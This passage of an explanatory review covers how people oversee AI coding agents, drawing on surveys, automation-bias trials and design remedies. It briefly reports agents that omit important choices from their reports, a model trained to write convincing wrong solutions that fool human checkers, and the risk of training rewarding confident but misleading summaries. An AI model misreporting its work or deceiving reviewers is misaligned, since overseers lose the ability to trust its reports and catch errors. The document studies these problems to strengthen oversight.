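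Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with almost 13,000 comments, to see how developers divide work with agents. Developers handed over review more than any other stage. Some had models from different companies check one another's work. Others ran separate AI reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, or had one agent criticise the work and another correct it until the critic had no more objections. Models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes, so they can miss these when checking one another's work.

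Other developers divided the work, leaving routine checks to agents and reviewing the result themselves. One had built a relay that passed messages between two agents but stopped and alerted the developer if anything odd happened. Developers made small corrections themselves when explaining them would take longer, and some also made the difficult decisions about a program's structure. Some did part of the work themselves to keep understanding the program. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "to keep the map in my head", deliberately making use of the fact that people remember things better when they produce them themselves.

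Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so their sample cannot show how common these habits are. They also did not test whether any of the habits led to better code.

Developers take shortcuts in the reviews they still do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, passing tests as proof that the code was right, and a quick look as enough to reveal problems. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Passing tests are strong evidence if they cover everything that matters, as one interviewee pointed out, but weak evidence if the agent based both the code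 and the tests on the same misreading of the request.

Another interviewee felt more confident when two different agents gave similar reports, even though the agents could share a defect. Interviewees also deferred to agents on subjects they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it looked right, and shipped it. That developer could truthfully say in a survey that they had reviewed all the code.

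### Oversight and "brain fry"

Supervising AI may also tire people in other jobs. The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies, as reported in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

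Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives the differences linked to oversight and to thoughts of quitting, and UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) gives those for decisions and errors:

| Groups compared | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Work needing more AI oversight, against work needing less | Mental effort | 14% more |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% more |
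| | Information overload | 19% more |
| Workers with "brain fry", against those without | Decision fatigue | 33% more |
| | Minor errors | 11% more |
| | Major errors | 39% more |
| | Intention to quit | 34% against 25% |

The first three differences are the most relevant to supervision, and they are modest. Oversight may not be the cause, because people with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and be more tired anyway. The larger differences are between people who say they are exhausted and people who do not, and exhausted people would probably report more mistakes whatever had tired them. The question about "brain fry" also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge what caused their fatigue as well as report it.

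Reports of "brain fry" were most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% among software engineers and about 9% among managers, according to ITPro. Axios reports that handing routine or repetitive tasks to AI can reduce the problem, so the kind of use seems to matter. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if employers conclude they need help to do it well.

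### Time spent checking in office work

Glean, a company that sells AI search tools and agents to businesses, claims that office workers spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, extra work it calls "botsitting". *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports the results of Glean's survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers.

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides the 6.4 hours a week that workers spend on this work into 2.3 hours giving AI the context it lacks, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging mistakes and a small remainder. Only about a third of the time is therefore spent on checking. Workers say AI saves them 11 hours a week, so Glean concludes that more than half of the savings disappear. But workers may already have allowed for checking when they estimated their savings, in which case Glean subtracts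 it twice. Glean also attributes much of the extra work to missing context, which its products supply.

The survey provides some evidence about how well people review. Forty-one per cent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they could not explain, and 12% said they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong. When a first answer isn't good enough, 60% run the same prompt through another tool, so they end up with several candidates for the same task even though no single product offered a choice.

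In a smaller survey, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026, *Usable Is Not Enough*) questioned 63 people, mostly researchers and students, after they had spent about 15 minutes with an AI literature review system that required their approval at three points. When asked how much they trusted its summaries without further checking, 35% answered 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. Participants reported their own trust, and the researchers did not measure how much anyone checked.

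### Where answers and records differ

People can describe their effort, habits and some of their motives, but they cannot report a mistake they never noticed. They can also misjudge how well they did. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), researchers scored people's simulated office work against a list of checks. Participants overestimated their scores by 27 percentage points on average, and those who thought they had done well did no better than the rest. They were judging their own work, and people reviewing an agent's work might be more or less accurate.

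Answers also depend on how questions are asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said that they read permission requests carefully, but 70% chose a statement about paying close attention to permissions. Similarly, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial understanding or none.

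Surveys and usage records both show that people loosen their supervision as they gain experience. They also show that volume is a problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers said that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents, and human comments became rarer at the company that doubled its pull requests. The clearest conflict in the evidence is that 48% of survey respondents say they read requests carefully, but only 14% of paid testers in Anthropic's trial rejected a dangerous command. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, so this does not prove that survey respondents exaggerate.

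Survey results are also hard to compare directly with logs, because surveys count people and logs count clicks. If a fifth of developers approve by default and each receives five times as many requests as other developers, more than half of all requests are approved unread, even if everyone answers the survey honestly. Comparing the same people's answers with their behaviour avoids this problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that did this. Developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behaviour did not match their stated intentions.

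## Trials of ways to improve human review

Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem, because they often intend to check more carefully than they do. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list more than 20 other remedies, from enforced breaks to questions that appear before a risky approval. They argue that prolonged use of AI agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that the companies that build and use agents should prevent this instead of leaving it to users. Some of the remedies are new proposals, but researchers have tested others, mostly with simulators, quizzes and short writing tasks.

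### Training, warnings and accountability

People may check an automated system more often once they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also inspect the tanks and gas flows themselves. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw this happen in training, where the aid raised no alarm for two of their ten faults.

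In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Warning only | Warning and experience of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings inspected per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were tiny (18% is two people out of 11), but the first difference is large. It had disappeared by the second silent fault, apparently because the other students had learned the same lesson from one real failure.

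The training had a narrow effect. When the aid raised an alarm for the last fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for faults more often when there was no alarm. A developer who has practised on diffs that leave out a requested feature may therefore get better at noticing omissions but no better at doubting an agent's explanation of a bug.

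About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked every reading they needed to reject it. Similarly, a log showing that a developer opened every file would not prove that they understood the code.

Training can also teach reviewers about automation bias directly. In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The reduction partly conflicts with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Such training is still useful, but it does not make a reviewer reliable. In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many mistakes as people working alone.

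In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 12 percentage points even though the doctors had training in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the others, the loss among those who consulted it was about 17 points. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

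Warnings are much cheaper than training, but seem to do less. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested these warnings in a randomised trial on clinical decisions and found that they failed. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review in June also found warning labels to be a weak safeguard.

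One reason may be that people who follow bad advice do not always overestimate the system. In the flight-simulator experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students often followed an aid's wrong recommendations. The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students thought it was right only 82% of the time, so a warning about its errors would have given them no new information. Removing the aid would not have helped either, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

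Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer automation errors. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed similar demands on professional pilots, and performance did not change significantly. Pilots already answer for their flights, so the extra demand may have added little.

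*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that both students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, assigning people responsibility does not guarantee that they will feel accountable, and the correlation may arise because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their outputs, and remain aware of this bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. The trials of warnings suggest that awareness will have little effect unless the system also makes checking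 practical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight primarily as an organisational problem and secondarily as one of interface design.

Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Skitka's two-person crews worked together, so their results do not show whether separate checks would help.

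None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that edits a company's website would not normally count as high-risk.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

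Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

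Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, they had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for the questions on which the AI picked the wrong ingredient were:

| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
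| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply about 67% with forcing and 72% without. Forcing is therefore most useful when following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, slightly fewer people followed the wrong suggestion with forcing, but the difference could be due to chance.

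The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex but not more mentally demanding.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, and others answered questions about how the result would change if a step were different. The rest answered both kinds of question or neither.

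The assumption questions led participants to accept fewer errors than the "what if" questions did, but neither kind differed significantly from having no questions, and asking both did not help. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but these conflicting results make the recommendation weak. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' preferences may not reliably show which questions reduce errors.

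*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. One possible explanation is that deciding first helps only people who can form a reasonable opinion. Most people can guess which food on a plate is starchy, but predicting violence is difficult even for specialists.

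A developer can decide first without writing any code. Before opening the four diffs for the logout bug, they could write down that the server seems to misread its clock, that a fix should change how it calculates the expiry time, and that a test with the clock ten minutes slow should pass. If all four diffs only lengthen the session, the mismatch will be obvious. However, a developer who writes down the wrong diagnosis may be more inclined to accept four diffs that match it.

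Some related evidence supports starting with the request. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied least on the model studied the task carefully, while those who relied most on it often skipped that step and copied whole paragraphs. The study did not assign these habits, so more careful people may simply have been more likely both to study the task and to rely less on the model.

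### Planted errors and fewer approvals

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so an organisation can plant some to make them more common. Airport security services do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners whether they spotted them. In a laboratory experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short periods of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

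Whether planting faults is worthwhile in code review depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose two in every 100 diffs are faulty. Adding nine diffs with planted faults would raise the share to about 10%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment without corrections, the miss rate fell from 31% to 19% between those two shares. With the same drop, the reviewer would catch about one extra real fault in every 400 diffs. At ten minutes per planted diff, each extra fault caught would take about six hours of additional reading. This would be worthwhile for a payment system but not for an internal web page. Someone must also make sure that no planted fault goes live.

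Employers can also use planted faults to measure how well someone reviews, which they can't do with approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they could respond to missed faults with a break, a change of task or more training. But a few planted faults are not enough to judge a reviewer. Someone who catches six out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A developer could, for example, become good at spotting the kinds of fault the company tends to plant.

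An organisation can also ask for approval only at the steps that matter. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. For everything else, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 60 prompts takes ten minutes. Spending two minutes on each of three prompts would take six minutes and give the developer enough time on each to find out what a command would delete.

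Reducing the number of prompts will not be enough alone, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Islam and colleagues, whose literature review system had only three checkpoints, conclude that designers should decide how much verification to require at each one. For a command that deletes data, the prompt could show the database's name and the number of records, and require the developer to type the name, so that the command could not be approved with a habitual click.

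### Displays that make checking easier

Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because reading and testing them also takes effort. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five experiments in which a total of 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In one experiment, larger payments also affected how much people overrelied.

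This fits Matějka and McKay's model of costly information, and it suggests judging any explanation from an agent by whether it reduces the work of checking. A paragraph on why a payment routine is correct does not save work if the developer has to read the whole routine to test it. A table of ten purchases with the expected and actual amounts lets them spot a rounding error in a minute. However, the evidence comes from mazes, where anyone can recognise a correct route once it is pointed out, whereas ten correct purchases do not show that the eleventh would be right.

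Showing fewer candidates also makes checking easier. In the experiment by Weisz and colleagues, engineers got no clear benefit from seeing five translations instead of one, so a developer probably loses little by starting with a single candidate and requesting another if it fails. Showing several makes more sense for page layouts, which people can compare at a glance.

A tool can also mark where candidates differ, which should help developers choose but may draw attention away from shared defects. A safer display would have two views, one comparing the candidates with one another and one comparing the request with what all the candidates share. Developers would then see that all four diffs leave the clock code unchanged.

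Published design guidance does not resolve this conflict. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) notes that Microsoft, Google and Apple all have guidelines for AI products. Apple's guidelines advise designers to offer only a few varied options and help people tell similar ones apart. But they also suggest that an app can list the most likely option first and preselect it, so that people don't have to read the rest. Both suggestions suit a choice of suggested replies or photo crops, where a mistake is easy to see and undo. With code diffs, preselection could settle the choice before the reviewer has read anything. A code review tool could instead leave every candidate unselected until the developer has opened the test results.

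### Tests and AI reviewers that go first

A person has less to read if tests or a second AI model remove bad candidates first. In Anthropic's trial, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But people may stop looking once they know the candidates have already been checked.

Whether that does harm depends on how good the filter is. Suppose 20% of diffs are defective and a developer who reads each for 12 minutes finds 70% of the defects, as in the earlier example, leaving defects in 6% of the diffs. If a filter first catches 70% of the defects and the developer then skims each diff for three minutes, defects remain in about 4%, a better result in a quarter of the time. If the filter catches only 20% of the defects, the same skimming leaves them in 12% of the diffs, twice as many as careful reading without a filter. An organisation therefore needs to measure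 what share of defects a filter catches before letting people rely on it.

People and AI reviewers can also make different mistakes. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by AI. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They mainly helped by rejecting false alarms, which is easier than finding a bug from scratch.

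An AI reviewer can also defer to another tool's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They asked AI models to judge whether a function was safe and varied the accompanying notes, which supposedly came from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others contained a false claim that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

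False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and true notes barely helped. When a note reported a missing check, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but they often accepted an assurance without looking. The pattern held in a second test on seven new models from four companies.

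Telling the models to treat assurances as claims that needed checking seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new code. Liu and Gao got better results with a separate step, in which the model checked each note against the code by itself and was then shown which notes had turned out to be false before it judged the function. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain was half as large for a second model and could have been due to chance.

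These results concern models, but they matter to people who rely on one agent to review another. If the first agent writes in its summary that it has validated all input, the second may pass code that it would otherwise have flagged. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing agent only the request and the diff. If a summary contains a safety claim, the developer should ask for a test of that claim.

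### Agents that make their work easier to check

Companies can also train models to produce work that is easier to review, and some have published rules for this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that a model that works very fast may need to take active steps so that people can oversee its work. It asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do and how confident it is. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to ask for clarification when a wrong guess would cause serious problems, to express relevant uncertainty, and to keep users informed of side effects.

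Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules help people stop an agent but do not make its work easier to read. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. All three documents describe intended behaviour, and none tests whether reviewers catch more mistakes as a result.

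A few experiments have tested related methods. In one from 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. This training also made people with limited time better at judging whether the model's solutions were right. But when the researchers trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, people became worse at spotting them. Readable solutions therefore help reviewers only if the model is also trained to be correct.

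Mitchell and colleagues worry that ordinary training could reward models for writing confident summaries. This would happen if a company treated approvals as a sign of success and tired reviewers approved whatever had a confident summary. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. Companies could reduce it by training on the results of careful audits instead of routine approvals.

An agent can also report what it decided and what it left unchecked. For the logout bug, the agent could usefully report that it extended the session, assumed that the server's clock was right, and did not test with a wrong clock. A developer could read this in seconds and go straight to the doubtful assumption. But agents sometimes leave important details out of their reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring systems can find important choices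 that an agent made without telling the user, and locate the evidence for them. It does not show whether the monitors' reports improve people's decisions.

Asking a question before starting can prevent a misreading shared by all four diffs, which the developer can't detect by comparing them. If a question takes three minutes of the developer's time, including the interruption, and a wrong guess wastes 40 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 7.5%. A question would therefore be worthwhile in the earlier example, where the chance of a shared misreading was 15%. An agent that asked whenever the chance was 1% would interrupt the developer too often.

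Agents are not always good at recognising when to ask for clarification. In the Ambig-SWE test, researchers removed important details from programming tasks. Models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, but did much better when they obtained the missing information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems for web and research tasks that performed better with people involved than alone. These studies measured task success and did not test how well people reviewed the results.

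An agent must also decide how many answers to present. A single recommendation saves reading time, but the analysts who worked with Claude Code adopted its preferred option 86% of the time. Where two approaches are defensible, the agent could give the best case for each and explain how the choice would affect the result, though Herdagdelen and colleagues did not test this. Where there is a right answer, several options help only if they differ in substance. Nogueira and colleagues found that rewording the request is unlikely to produce such differences, so a developer who wants a real alternative would do better to ask a different model or specify a different approach.

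### A review plan for five tasks

A developer with one hour for five tasks can combine the better-supported remedies. Suppose the tasks are a payment calculation, the logout bug, missing error messages, a new layout for a settings page, and the removal of an unused function. By default, the developer might request four candidates for each task and skim all 20.

The plan instead starts with ten minutes of preparation before the agents begin. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already do some oversight at this stage by limiting what agents may do and planning the work with them. For each task, the developer takes two minutes to write down what a correct result would do and one test that a plausible but wrong result would fail. The agents can ask about gaps in these notes. They run in a sandbox and need approval only to delete data or change a live system.

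The developer requests one candidate for every task except the layout and divides the remaining 50 minutes according to how much harm a mistake could do.

| Task | Candidates | Main check | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment calculation | 1 | Compare amounts worked out in advance for several currencies, then read the whole diff | 28 |
| Logout bug | 1 | Run the test with a slow clock, then read the part that calculates the expiry time | 6 |
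| Error messages | 1 | Trigger each error and read its message | 5 |
| Settings page | 4 | Choose from screenshots, then check only the chosen version | 6 |
| Unused function | 1 | Search other programs for anything that still uses it | 5 |

Automatic tests run before the developer reviews anything, and the agents fix any failures. A second model then reviews the payment diff without seeing the first agent's summary. The developer finishes one task before opening the next, and leaves a short note if an urgent question forces a switch. A dashboard like the one in ParallelPilot could show which agents are waiting.

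The search formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Assume, as before, that each candidate independently has a 20% chance of a defect and that finding one takes ten minutes of reading on average. A defect in the payment calculation does ten times as much harm as one in any other task. In the second column, tests catch half of the defects and the agents repair those. The figures are the expected harm from the five merged changes, where 1 is the harm from one ordinary defect.

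| How the developer spends the hour | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skims 20 candidates for three minutes each and picks ones that look clean | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Prepares for ten minutes, then reads one candidate per task for ten minutes each | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Follows the plan | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These figures don't include any defects that the preparation prevents or that the second model's review catches. They also don't account for reading working better on some kinds of defect than on others. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, and a developer should adjust it to their own records. For example, if tests cover the payment code well but not the logout code, some of the 28 minutes should move to the logout bug.

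Most of the remaining harm in the plan comes from the four smaller tasks, where the developer finds only about 42% of the defects. If that is too few, the developer could run three tasks in the hour instead of five, or wait until the next day to remove the unused function.
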